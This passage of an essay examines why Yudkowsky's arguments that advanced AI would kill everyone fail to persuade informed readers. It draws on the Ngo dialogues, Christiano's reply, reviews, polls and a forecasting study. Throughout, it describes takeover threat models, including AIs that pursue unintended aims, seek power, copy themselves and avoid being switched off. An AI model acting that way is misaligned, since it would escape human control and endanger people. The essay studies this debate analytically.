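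I think Ngo made the stronger case in this exchange, though it shows only that Yudkowsky should have been less certain. But Yudkowsky had replied differently when Ngo first raised the point, saying that trusting an abstraction too much is what it might feel like "from the inside to not get an abstraction".

That could be true. Someone who didn't understand thermodynamics might well think physicists rely on it too much. But someone who correctly saw that a theory had been stretched too far would say the same thing, so Ngo's doubt isn't evidence that he lacked an insight. The following year Yudkowsky also treated other people's failure to write a list like his as a sign of what they lacked.

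### The request for predictions

Ngo couldn't see what Yudkowsky saw, so he asked for successful predictions. If expected utility was as deep an idea as Yudkowsky thought, it should have led to surprising predictions that people could check. He pointed out that people often fall for elegant theories that fit what they already know, and that scientists guard against this by making predictions in advance.

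Yudkowsky offered some ordinary predictions. People want some things more than others, think some events are more likely than others, and act on both. If a regulation stops someone from making money in one way, they will look for another. Ngo said that everyone already knew these things. Yudkowsky compared him to a critic who refuses to credit evolutionary psychology for predicting that people enjoy sex, because that is common sense. He argued that people could have evolved to love rolling down hills instead.

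Yudkowsky is right that a familiar fact can support a theory if the theory makes that fact more likely than its rivals do. But Ngo's view also predicts that people will look for ways around a regulation. He agreed that people pursue goals, but doubted that much more capable AIs would have to pursue them in dangerous ways. So the ordinary predictions don't help us choose between the two views.

Yudkowsky said he would love to have detailed predictions that no other theory made, but compared this to wanting ten billion dollars. He said there were only two major examples of general intelligence to learn from, natural selection and human beings, and everyone had already seen what they did. He thought it was better to reason as well as possible from what was available, and adjust one's confidence, than to give up. Ngo replied that he was pointing out a warning sign that Yudkowsky seemed to deny,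 not asking anyone to give up.

They continued in the comments after MIRI published the transcript. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* reprints the main exchange. Yudkowsky said that Ngo was treating two kinds of idea as one. Newton's theory of gravity is a claim about the world, and it gained trust when astronomers used it to find Neptune. Probability theory is more like arithmetic, so it would be odd to ask for a similar discovery to support it. The sensible question is whether it fits some part of the world closely enough to be useful there.

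Ngo replied that he first needed to know whether the abstraction made sense. From outside, Yudkowsky's explanations sounded to him like the investor George Soros explaining events by his theory of "reflexivity", an idea that may be loose enough to fit almost anything. The best remedy would be for Yudkowsky to explain the whole abstraction, but that was proving so difficult that Ngo had asked for impressive predictions as a backup.

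This was a reasonable request, since Ngo could check a prediction without sharing the insight behind it. When another reader argued that Yudkowsky should trust his own intuitions, Ngo agreed, but said he was asking what other people should believe if they had no time to take in and assess those intuitions. Those people are in the same position as the student who reads both van Inwagen and Lewis.

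### A prediction about bacteria

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, told Ngo that he relied on the same sense of which theories generalize well, and that he too knew no quick way to make it visible. But as homework, he suggested that people study physics or economics and look for applications of the ideas unlike any they had seen before.

He also made a prediction about bacteria. A bacterium needs various chemicals and can often turn one into another, say A into B when it has too much A, and B into A when it has too much B. If it did both at once, it would burn energy and end up where it started, like Clara with her apple. Wentworth predicted that at any given time, we should be able to assign each chemical a value so that the cell suppresses every reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. He hadn't seen any experiments that tested this.

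He added that if a cell seemed to break the rule, it was probably doing something useful that nobody had yet understood. Adam Shimi, who was studying how alignment researchers reason, worried that this would let the theory explain away any counterexample. He liked Wentworth's answer, which was that this was also a prediction. If biologists studied the exception and found nothing useful going on, that would count heavily against the theory.

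Ngo called Wentworth's prediction very useful and thought collecting more like it was one of the most promising ways to make progress. But even if experiments confirmed it, they would show only that cells avoid waste. A bacterium can have coherent preferences in this sense without threatening anyone's plans for the future.

Wentworth considered coherence and consequentialism different, and thought a system could have a good deal of one without the other. Although he thinks he understands the idea, he said he knew of no good mathematical definition of what Yudkowsky meant by consequentialism. That made it hard to check that two people were talking about the same thing, a problem mathematicians don't have with the abc conjecture because they agree on what it says.

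Shimi wanted Yudkowsky to explain how he could see at a glance that an alignment proposal would fail, so that other people could test his reasoning. Shimi compared this to work on a famous question in computer science, whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Researchers have proved that certain general strategies can't answer it, so nobody has to examine each new attempt from scratch. Yudkowsky had said that explaining what kind of theory he was using would take a series of essays he had no time to write. Shimi urged him to write it. Ngo, though unconvinced by Yudkowsky, agreed with him about how people learn, and thought it would be more useful for him to correct researchers' particular mistakes until they had enough examples to generalize from.

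### How much Ngo understood

Ngo thought he now had a reasonable outline of the idea. He wrote in the comments that he could probably come up with an analogy about as good as Soares's laser analogy. But he couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky found the idea more compelling because he understood its details and implications better, or because the two of them had different intuitions about how far to trust abstractions.

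The transcripts give some evidence, because Ngo and Yudkowsky several times did roughly the things on Hills's list of abilities. The list is about understanding why something is true, so we can't use it to show that Yudkowsky's claim is true, but we can use it to judge how well Ngo had grasped the argument.

Ngo put Yudkowsky's argument into his own words well. Late in the second session he said that people would build AIs that solve very difficult problems by searching through many options, that the search would have to be general and flexible, and that it would therefore be hard to keep within safe limits. Soares thought this was a good summary. Yudkowsky objected to "have to" because, as he always said, he was talking about what happens by default. Most of his corrections to Ngo's written summaries were similar. He changed "the" core concept to "a" concept, and "will be very hard" to "I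 don't currently see how". These changes matter, but they affect how strong and central the claim is more than how it works.

Ngo did less well at predicting what Yudkowsky would say about new cases. Yudkowsky asked him to guess why an AI that did science would be more worrying than one that proved theorems. Ngo suggested that people would have to judge scientific results themselves, whereas a computer could check a proof, and that science requires a lot of knowledge about the world. Yudkowsky accepted both reasons, though he would have put the second differently. Ngo didn't mention that a scientist also has to plan experiments, the reason most closely connected with steering towards outcomes.

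Later Ngo asked why a planning system couldn't be non-consequentialist about the plans it produced. Yudkowsky asked him to predict the answer. Ngo guessed that if people trained an AI by rating its plans, it would learn to produce plans that got high ratings, which might not be good plans. This is a real worry, but Yudkowsky had a different answer in mind. He said Ngo was asking for "nonwet water". A plan that works is already a path to an outcome, whatever kind of system produced it.

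Ngo also had to ask whether writing a poem a few words at a time counted as planning, and whether a footballer dribbling a ball was searching. Eleanor would have had to call her friend about eggs for the same reason. So by the end of the second session, Ngo could explain the argument but couldn't reliably extend it.

Ngo's next question shows more understanding than those answers do. He described an AI that works out the best plan for an imaginary situation, and suggested that it could reason about consequences without choosing its own actions for their consequences. He couldn't have drawn this distinction, which Yudkowsky's account tends to blur, if he had missed the idea completely. Yudkowsky agreed that such a system was possible and might be somewhat safer, but warned that it could become the dangerous kind if someone simply gave it the real world as its imaginary situation. That is a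 good reason to think the distinction might not protect anyone for long.

When Ngo asked for the same in return, Yudkowsky said he wasn't sure he could summarize Ngo's position without turning it into a straw man. The following week Soares suggested that each man paraphrase the other. Yudkowsky said this would be harder for him than usual, because he found it painful to type out "epistemic helplessness", which Ngo wasn't defending. Judging by their paraphrases, Ngo understood Yudkowsky better than Yudkowsky understood him.

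### Why the idea didn't get across

The explanation was partly to blame. Yudkowsky acknowledged in a preface that he had come with things to say while Ngo had come with questions, and that he sometimes seemed to be evading those questions as a result. He moved between "deep problem-solving patterns", consequentialism, utility and coherence without saying exactly how they were related. Soares's notes on the same conversations, which he wrote within a few days, are much easier to follow.

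Yudkowsky also left things out on purpose. He thought that true ideas about how to build very capable AI were too dangerous to publish. He told Ngo in their later session that stating a true theory of this kind would harm the world, and that an argument from a false one would be unsound. As a result, Ngo never heard some of Yudkowsky's reasons. Pessimism is about what a hearer can gain from being told something, so it can't explain why Ngo didn't understand those reasons.

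Lack of practice probably explains some of what remained. Ngo had trouble with new cases, as we would expect of someone who has heard a good explanation but done few exercises, and the physics students had the same trouble. But the one exercise that Yudkowsky described in detail would have taught Ngo to spot incoherent choices, and Ngo never denied that such choices are wasteful. He doubted that useful AIs would have to be dangerous consequentialists, and no amount of practice at pumping money from imaginary agents would have shown him whether they would.

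Someone could test this explanation by giving people like Ngo a set of exercises, then checking both how well they predict Yudkowsky's answers and whether they come to agree with him. If they got much better at predicting his answers and still disagreed, they would be rejecting an idea they understood.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, comes close to being such a person. He summarized the debate for his newsletter that November and sent a draft to both men. His version of Yudkowsky's argument, which he and Yudkowsky go through in detail, is roughly this. An AI that can change the world must produce plans that have a large effect, and the simplest way to find them is to forecast consequences and search for ways around obstacles. People will keep selecting AIs that can do impressive things, and eventually some will reason this way. But selecting for ability doesn't determine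 what the plans aim at, and most aims would lead an AI to seek power and avoid being shut down.

Yudkowsky again objected to the phrase "main argument", and to some of the other wording. Shah then said he emphatically agreed that consequentialist reasoning is a major danger, that plans with large effects require it, and that people will build AIs that produce such plans. Yudkowsky had been trying to get this idea across to Ngo for days. But Shah was much less worried than Yudkowsky, for three reasons. He thought imperfect safety measures might work long enough for people to use AI to prevent a catastrophe. He thought AIs might have good enough aims without much special effort. And he expected people to cooperate to some extent in avoiding the riskiest projects.

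Yudkowsky's explanation was that people who worry less than he does describe their hopes too abstractly. When asked how powerful their helpful AI is, they picture it designing tiny machines, but when asked how safe it is, they picture it giving a mathematician a hint. This is a shrewd warning and a good reason to ask Shah for details. It also closely resembles Ngo's complaint about Yudkowsky, that people can make an idea fit whatever they need if it stays abstract.

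Ngo himself rejected Yudkowsky's views less completely. At the end of the third session he said he had a reasonable broad outline of them and hadn't yet changed his mind much, perhaps because he hadn't had time to absorb them. He expected his opinions to shift toward Yudkowsky's, but probably not most of the way.

Another possible reason Yudkowsky's idea didn't persuade Ngo is that it isn't true as stated. Even Yudkowsky thought the strongest form, a claim about every capable mind, was false. The more careful version, about the AIs people are likely to build first, is harder to assess, and the forecasts the two men made in 2021 don't settle it. Ngo predicted that AI would be able to do mathematics "shallowly", as it plays Go. Yudkowsky agreed that mathematics was probably shallower than science, and mostly doubted that even GPT-5, if it was just a larger GPT-3, would write correct scientific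 papers.

AI has since proved the Riemann hypothesis in the proof that Lean checked in November 2026, but developers no longer train their best systems just by making GPT-3 larger. Yudkowsky had also said in advance that if training produced an AI that could do real science, he would suspect that it had learned to think deeply. So he and Ngo can each see the proof as what they expected. To tell who was right, we would need to know whether AIs that can do such work also tend to pursue aims that nobody gave them, and how hard it is to stop them.

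## A list and a book that left many readers unconvinced

In 2022, the year after his conversations with Ngo, Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", a long post with 43 numbered points about why he thought AGI would kill everyone if its developers continued on their present path. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people. Yudkowsky had tried several times to write something better organised but had given up, partly because each reader wanted him to answer a different objection first. He and Soares tried again with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book for people new to the subject.

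Both works persuaded some people, but several of the best-prepared readers rejected the conclusion. Unlike Ngo on Discord, these readers had time to reread the argument and write down exactly where they disagreed.

### Points 39 and 41

Most of the list is about AI. For example, Yudkowsky argues that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try". They can learn from weak AIs, but if the first AI that can kill everyone has the wrong aims, nobody will be left to correct the mistake.

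In point 39, Yudkowsky says he worked out these dangers without prompting, and finds it hard to expect good work from people who waited for somebody else to persuade them. He calls the ability to notice such problems "an opaque piece of cognitive machinery" and doesn't know how to train it in others. In point 41, he says that reading the list can't make anyone a core alignment researcher, and that his peers would be people who could have written it from scratch, unprompted. Nobody else wrote one in the five years or so when he was busy with other things, which he takes as a sign that nobody else could. He allows that someone might have the knowledge but lack the writing skill, though he isn't hopeful.

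This differs in two ways from the claims of special insight it resembles. Yudkowsky is talking about readers who "nod along" with him, not about opponents. And the ability he thinks they lack goes beyond understanding. Nothing on Hills's list of abilities requires a person to discover a reason for herself. A physics student may be able to explain Newton's third law and apply it correctly to trucks she has never seen, even though she would never have thought of the law herself. Similarly, a reader could understand all 43 points and still fail Yudkowsky's test. She might also be able to judge them, as mathematicians can find the error in a proof they couldn't have written.

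In *On AGI Ruin*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts most of the list. He distinguishes reading the arguments from being able to recreate them and produce similar ones in answer to new objections, but he doubts that this ability is so hard to teach. He says he once had no "security mindset", the habit of looking for ways a system could fail, and picked some up from years of reading Yudkowsky's examples. This is only his own assessment, but if he is right, Yudkowsky has already passed on some of it, even without the homework exercises he wanted in 2021.

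Yudkowsky also warned that the list wasn't for beginners. He assumed readers already accepted two ideas that Soares had relied on in his laser analogy: that a highly intelligent AI could have almost any goal (orthogonality), and that almost any goal would give it reasons to gain power and stay switched on (instrumental convergence). He wrote that readers who didn't see why these were true needed a different introduction.

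MIRI's website has an abridged version, last updated in May 2025, that explains both ideas at the start. It omits points 39 and 41 but keeps Yudkowsky's complaint that the field of AI safety is making no real progress. A note at the end says that the last part is shorter but gives no reason. The cuts therefore don't show that he changed his mind, but they make it easier to see that the argument about AI never depended on who could have written it.

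### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, answered the list with 19 agreements and 27 disagreements in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and permanently taking control from humanity, that this could happen soon, and that there may be no consensus about the danger until it is already serious.

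Christiano's last disagreement is with point 41. He thinks the list mainly collects points that people had already made, so it is better evidence of Yudkowsky's gifts as a writer than of a unique ability to find problems. He says the list mostly serves rhetoric or teaching, and that other researchers had no particular reason to prioritise writing one. He adds that Yudkowsky's choice of important ideas reflects his own interests. For comparison, Christiano cites a report from his own centre on how to get an AI to reveal what it knows. He says it describes at least ten difficulties as serious as the roughly twenty technical ones on Yudkowsky's list, and that about half of the ten are not on that list.

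Christiano is right that the lack of another list doesn't suggest that nobody else could write one, unless people able to write one would probably have done so. Zvi gives a further reason to doubt that they would have, which is that readers would not have put up with so much ranting and contempt from anyone else. The report from Christiano's centre is weaker evidence than he suggests, because he had been discussing these questions with Yudkowsky for years and can't show that he would have found the difficulties unprompted. But it does show that Yudkowsky wasn't the only person finding serious problems and writing them down.

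Christiano also sees no reason to defer to Yudkowsky about what a good plan for surviving AI would look like, because he thinks Yudkowsky has no special expertise in how research makes progress. If the past twenty years support Yudkowsky's intuitions, Yudkowsky should be able to make better predictions than people who don't share them, and Christiano offers to compete with him. Otherwise, they should go by the arguments. Two experienced mathematicians with opposite hunches about a theorem would settle the matter by looking for a proof.

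In a comment below the reply, Ngo drew a stronger conclusion from his own conversations with Yudkowsky. He thought that if Yudkowsky understood his ideas well enough to justify such confidence, he wouldn't have found them so hard to explain. This inference is too quick, since people can understand something and still explain it badly, like Sliwa's Julie. Ngo also acknowledged that some of Yudkowsky's earlier listeners had been very bad at following him. Christiano's disagreement is stronger evidence, because he, like Lewis, was a well-prepared listener.

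### The argument of the book

The book was supposed to need no preparation. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI companies are trying to build superintelligence, AI that is better than people at every mental task.
2. They grow their AIs by training them instead of designing them by hand, so they can't choose what a superintelligence will want.
3. It will probably want something strange, and a world full of flourishing people won't be the most efficient way to get it.
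4. If its aims conflict with ours, it will win.
5. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but nobody would survive this one to learn from it.
6. So if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments have to stop the attempt. They propose making it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

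On the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares quote praise from Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who calls the book clearly written and compelling, and from Jon Wolfsthal, who advised a US president on national security. Some reviewers found it much less clear. In *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a reader who had hoped to learn why experts are so worried about AI complains that the book didn't explain it. Transformer's *Book Review* accepts the warning but calls the book a chore to read. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* sets aside the quality of the writing, arguing that all that matters is whether the book is right.

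### A missed step and a rejected premise

An unpersuaded reviewer may have missed a step in the argument, or may have followed it and rejected a premise, and it can be hard to tell which. Collier seems to have done both in *More Was Possible*.

Clara Collier worries about superintelligence herself and knows Yudkowsky's earlier writing well. She objects that the book depends on fast takeoff, the idea that AI will jump quickly from below human ability to far above it. Yudkowsky and Soares give this idea two sentences in the introduction and never defend it. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the levels of a village idiot and Einstein, and Collier pointed out in September 2025 that it had already spent plenty of time there. He replied to an early version of her review that his arguments don't depend on fast takeoff, in which case she has rejected a premise he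 doesn't need.

Collier writes that if AI improves gradually, "it follows that we'll have more than one shot at the goal". That doesn't follow. Even if AI improves slowly for twenty years, at some point there will be a first AI that could defeat everyone, and whatever people have learned by then will come from AIs that couldn't. Similarly, a pilot who trains for months in a simulator still has to make a first real landing.

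But simulators make a pilot's first landing much safer, and Collier has a better objection along these lines. She says most researchers expect future AIs to be similar enough to present ones that studying present ones is useful. Christiano had made this objection more precisely about the list. He complained that Yudkowsky moves between claiming that people must succeed on the first critical try and claiming that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments before it. Christiano restates the argument correctly and disputes a premise, accepting the first claim but rejecting the second.

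If someone explained the missing step to Collier, she would have to withdraw a sentence, but she could keep her main objection. How much weak AIs can teach us about strong ones is a question about AI, and a reader can't answer it just by following the argument more carefully.

Other critics dispute different premises. Zvi accepts that people would have very little chance of aligning AI if they had to do it quickly and on the first try, but he isn't convinced that they will have to do it quickly. Yudkowsky expects that within two years of one group becoming able to destroy the world, five more will be able to, but Zvi thinks one group might stay ahead for longer. Kraus (2025) also questions the book's case in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

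There may be a more systematic way to find out who has followed the argument. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose that people who decide whether to release an AI should have to show that they understand the case for its safety by explaining it, reasoning with it, predicting from it, challenging it and revising it. They would also list what they don't grasp and say whether it matters. Barrett and colleagues used the book's argument as one of two trial cases and found that they could devise such tests, but they haven't yet given them to anyone. This is a fairer test than asking whether a reader agrees with the argument or could have written it herself, because she could pass by challenging it well.

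### Believing it without understanding it

Some readers surely failed to grasp how the book's conclusion is supposed to follow, and pessimism about testimonial understanding may explain why. But it doesn't explain why they didn't believe the conclusion, because people can believe what they don't understand, as Newton believed the angel. If Yudkowsky and Soares know that superintelligence would kill everyone, a reader who reasonably trusted them could come to know it too, without understanding why. So an unpersuaded reader has also declined to take their word for it, and that needs a separate explanation.

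Readers are supposed to judge the book's arguments for themselves, and to some extent they do, but they also take a good deal on the word of an author they trust.

People find a strange claim harder to believe when they can't see how it could be true. If a friend tells you that your quiet neighbour is a spy, you will probably want to know how your friend found out and what there is to spy on. Poor understanding can contribute to disbelief, but only when trust is limited, because a patient who trusts her doctor completely can believe a diagnosis without understanding it.

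A talk at Harvard in March 2026 suggests that people can raise their estimates of AI risk in about an hour. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then discussed counterarguments with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and took questions. Before and after the event, the audience chose a range for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly bad if companies proceed largely unimpeded. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) matched the before and after answers of 89 people and found that the median rose from 40–60% to 60–80%.

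Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. If people had to understand the argument before believing it, we might expect the experts to have changed their estimates most, since they had the background to understand it easily. The newcomers may have relied partly on Soares's word. They were also hearing the arguments for the first time, while the experts had probably already made up their minds. Kestin and Soares didn't test what anyone understood, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations. The audience had also chosen to attend, and may have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard.

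Short written arguments have much less effect. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by the research group AI Impacts, reports a poll of about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or disempowerment, read one argument and estimated it again. In the main round, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

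AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes an argument close to the book's, that people will build highly capable AIs that pursue goals, fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and lose control of the future to the AIs. Arguments about dangerous new agents like these raised estimates less than arguments about ordinary human activities getting out of control.

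In an early round of the poll, which included counterarguments below each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and only seven raised them. This suggests that readers' opinions depend heavily on whose reasons they hear. But the poll was casual, and some answers were very odd. People rated a dummy argument, merely that AI might contribute a lot to music, the third most compelling of the eleven.

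### Whose word to take

The simplest explanation for why readers don't take Yudkowsky's word is that they don't trust him much. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* mentions scandals involving people inspired by his Harry Potter fan fiction and calls the book's argument "not well developed". The scandals are a poor reason to doubt what he says about AI, and his record on AI matters more. Collier credits him with founding the field of AI safety but points out that he was sceptical for years about neural networks, the technology behind present AI. He has admitted this was a mistake. A reader could reasonably think he is worth listening to about whether AI is dangerous but still not trust him when he is nearly certain.

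Readers who want to rely on experts can also choose other experts. Kestin and Soares compare their audience with 1,321 AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The researchers' median estimate was 5%, and their mean was 16.2%. Someone who deferred to the typical researcher would disagree with Yudkowsky as a result, thinking AI quite dangerous but the book's conclusion probably false.

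This may explain why the argument from expert opinion did worst of all at raising people's estimates in the AI Impacts poll. Readers were told that experts thought extinction a serious possibility, with 5% given as an example. Before reading any argument, people's median estimate was already 11%, and the average was 24%. A commenter on the results suggested that readers may have moved toward the experts' number, which would mean the argument failed to raise their estimates because they believed it.

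Yudkowsky could object that most AI researchers have never studied his argument. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gives this some support. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 responded, two-thirds of them academics. Only 21% said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, while 63% had at most heard of it. (The abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all.) People who knew the term better were less likely to think that others overstate the risk of catastrophe.

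Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. The evidence for this is thin. The correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Concern could also lead to familiarity, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. About 9% of respondents were safety researchers, mostly from one fellowship programme, and they tended both to know the terms and to be concerned. 51% of all respondents agreed that advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation and control, so many may have known the idea without its name.

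Field also gave respondents a short reading, chosen at random from three warnings about technology and an ordinary news story about AI. None of the readings changed their views significantly. But the readings took less than five minutes, and only 87 people reached the questions that followed, so we can't infer what experts would think after studying the argument for a month.

So Yudkowsky has a fair reason to discount the opinions of some researchers, but not those of Christiano, Ngo or Shah, who have studied his argument closely. An outsider who listens only to people like them will still hear conflicting opinions, though the disagreement is narrower than the book's title suggests. Christiano and Collier both take the danger seriously but reject Yudkowsky's near-certainty and his view of what would help.

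### What the two camps disagree about

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) looked for disputed premises on a larger scale, using language models to pick out the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. They found 209 conclusions about whether AI threatens human existence, of which 106 were concerned and 87 sceptical. The two camps disagreed mainly about what will happen and what would cause it, and seldom about current facts.

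For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun is sceptical and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy is concerned. They agree about what AI can do now and consider human extinction unacceptable, but disagree about how soon much stronger AI will arrive and whether people could recover from its failures. LeCun expects a personal AI assistant to protect its owner from manipulative AIs, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy thinks keeping a superintelligence safe forever is as hopeless as building a perpetual motion machine.

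The analysis covers only what guests said in public, and the models had to fill in at least one unstated premise for about three-quarters of the conclusions they studied. Still, it fits what Christiano and Collier wrote. Both could explain Yudkowsky's reasoning to someone else, but they doubt his forecasts.

Evidence about AI should help with such doubts more than another explanation would. If safety methods that worked on one generation of AIs kept failing on the next, Christiano and Collier would have good reason to worry more. Yudkowsky would have a weaker reason to become hopeful if the methods kept working, because he expects many of the worst problems to appear only once an AI is strong enough to be dangerous.

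## Twenty-two forecasters asked to explain themselves to each other

Christiano could restate Yudkowsky's argument and still reject it, but he is only one reader and had studied the subject for years. To find out whether people usually still disagree about AI once they understand each other, someone would have to bring the two camps together for weeks and check what each had learned. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, did roughly this in the spring of 2023.

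The institute had already seen the disagreement in a larger forecasting tournament in 2022. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Superforecasters are generalists with excellent records of predicting political and economic events, mostly a year or two ahead. Neither group persuaded the other. Afterwards the blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had hardly heard the arguments before, and that a couple of months of scattered discussion might not be enough for even a smart person to absorb them.

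If he was right, the problem was a lack of understanding, and more explanation might have solved it. The institute designed its next project partly to test this, and *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

### Eight weeks of discussion

They recruited 11 sceptical participants, nine superforecasters and two experts, who had put the chance of extinction below 1% in the tournament and given good reasons. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, had recommended many of them as people who could explain their views clearly.

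The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this may be the most important century in history. They also questioned specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Everyone argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other camp, and the two tried to summarise each other's views. Psychologists call this an adversarial collaboration.

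Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, both before and after the exchange. Such a catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy tiny, for at least a million years.

| | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

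After eight weeks, the most worried sceptic was still less worried than the least worried member of the other camp. The sceptics' median rose very slightly while their average fell, so they did not clearly move in either direction.

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, moving towards the sceptics, and none raised them. But three of the six said they had changed their minds because politicians and the public were taking the danger more seriously after the release of GPT-4 that March. One of these three went from 60% to 30%. Only one of the six gave a reason that might have come from the discussions, a better idea of how often other species died out after humans appeared. The project had no comparison group of people who followed the news without talking to the other camp, so nobody can tell how much the discussions changed the estimates.

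The journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (*Risk Analysis*, 2025), covers two such studies. Small changes may be normal when opponents work together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated.

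### Whether each camp could state the other's case

At the end, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. They then compared what the sceptics said for themselves with what the concerned participants said on the sceptics' behalf:

| Sceptics' own arguments | The concerned camp's version |
|---|---|
| Many things would have to go wrong in a short time | Extinction would take several unprecedented failures |
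| Killing everyone is hard | Killing everyone is hard, even if killing many people isn't |
| Theory shouldn't count for much without real examples | The case for danger is mostly theoretical |
| People will probably learn to control AI | People have controlled other dangerous technologies |
| There is little evidence that AIs will want to harm people | |
| 2100 is too soon | |

The concerned camp got four of the six. One member also came close to the last by naming the time it takes to fit AI into the economy as the sceptics' most interesting point.

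The sceptics did at least as well at explaining the concerned participants' view. They mentioned that alignment is a hard technical problem, that companies have reasons to be careless, that AI has progressed faster than expected, and that past trends are a poor guide to something unprecedented. They also mentioned instrumental convergence, which Yudkowsky's list had taken for granted. While arguing the concerned side, one sceptic, whom the researchers call Blake, even scolded the sceptics for their "smug dismissiveness" about it. The main point the sceptics added was that people should be careful about extreme dangers even when these are improbable. The concerned participants seldom said this, presumably because they didn't think the danger improbable.

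This is good evidence that most participants knew what the other camp thought and why, but weaker evidence that they grasped it. Explaining a view in your own words is only one of the abilities on Hills's list, and Ngo could do that for Yudkowsky's argument while still having trouble with new cases. A harder test would be to describe an AI that neither camp had discussed and ask each sceptic what a concerned participant would say about it. The researchers also judged the summaries themselves rather than asking participants whether the other camp had understood them, and a few participants complained unprompted that it hadn't.

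Rosenberg and colleagues accept that a deeper level of understanding may take longer to reach. They call their evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion, and "moderate" seems right. But Alexander suggested that the participants hadn't taken in the arguments, and after a median of 80 hours the sceptics plainly had. Ngo and Yudkowsky's talks could have failed for reasons ranging from poor explanation to a false conclusion, and poor explanation is now much less likely to be the reason in this case.

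### Looking for questions that would change minds

The two camps also looked for cruxes, the researchers' term for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's estimates of the chance of catastrophe. From about 250 ideas they chose 33 for forecasts of about ten minutes each, and gave a few of the most promising about an hour. Participants estimated how likely an event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers could then work out each participant's estimate if the event didn't happen, because the two estimates of catastrophe, weighted by how likely each case is, must average to the participant's current one.

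One question did better than the rest at bringing people together. Will METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group, find by the end of 2030 that the best AIs can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off? For Yael, a concerned participant, the sum was:

(31.5% × 30.5%) + (68.5% × 19.4%) ≈ 22.9%

Yael thought there was a 31.5% chance that the testers would find these abilities. Yael's estimate of catastrophe would then rise to 30.5%, and would otherwise fall to 19.4%. Blake, who started at 0.20%, would go to 0.22% or stay at almost exactly 0.20%. So the two were 22.7 percentage points apart, and would be about 30.3 points apart if the answer was yes and 19.2 if it was no. Taking a compromise between their forecasts, a 22.2% chance of yes, the gap they should expect is:

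(22.2% × 30.3) + (77.8% × 19.2) ≈ 21.7 points

The best available question would therefore narrow the gap between this typical pair by about one point, or 5%, mainly because a few quiet years would reassure Yael.

Part of the reason is arithmetic. Someone who now puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a one in ten chance of later raising that estimate to 1%. Anyone who is nearly certain has to expect that future evidence probably won't change their mind much. The median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, if the testers did find these abilities, but the sceptics didn't expect that to happen.

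Readers can also learn little from the numbers about the reasoning behind them. In *The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting*, a reader who thinks the institute's collaboration did better than most forecasting projects complains of still being unable to use its cruxes to revise a model of the world. That is a fair complaint from somebody who wants to understand the danger. Learning that Yael would go from 22.9% to 30.5% is rather like learning that the moon causes the tides without learning how. The institute has kept looking for better questions. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and drew 75 questions from the interviews.

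### Whose change of mind would count

Another question would be expected to drive the camps further apart. It asked whether at least three of five alignment researchers would halve their own estimates of catastrophe by 2030. The five were Neel Nanda and four researchers already mentioned, Christiano, Soares, Ngo and Shah.

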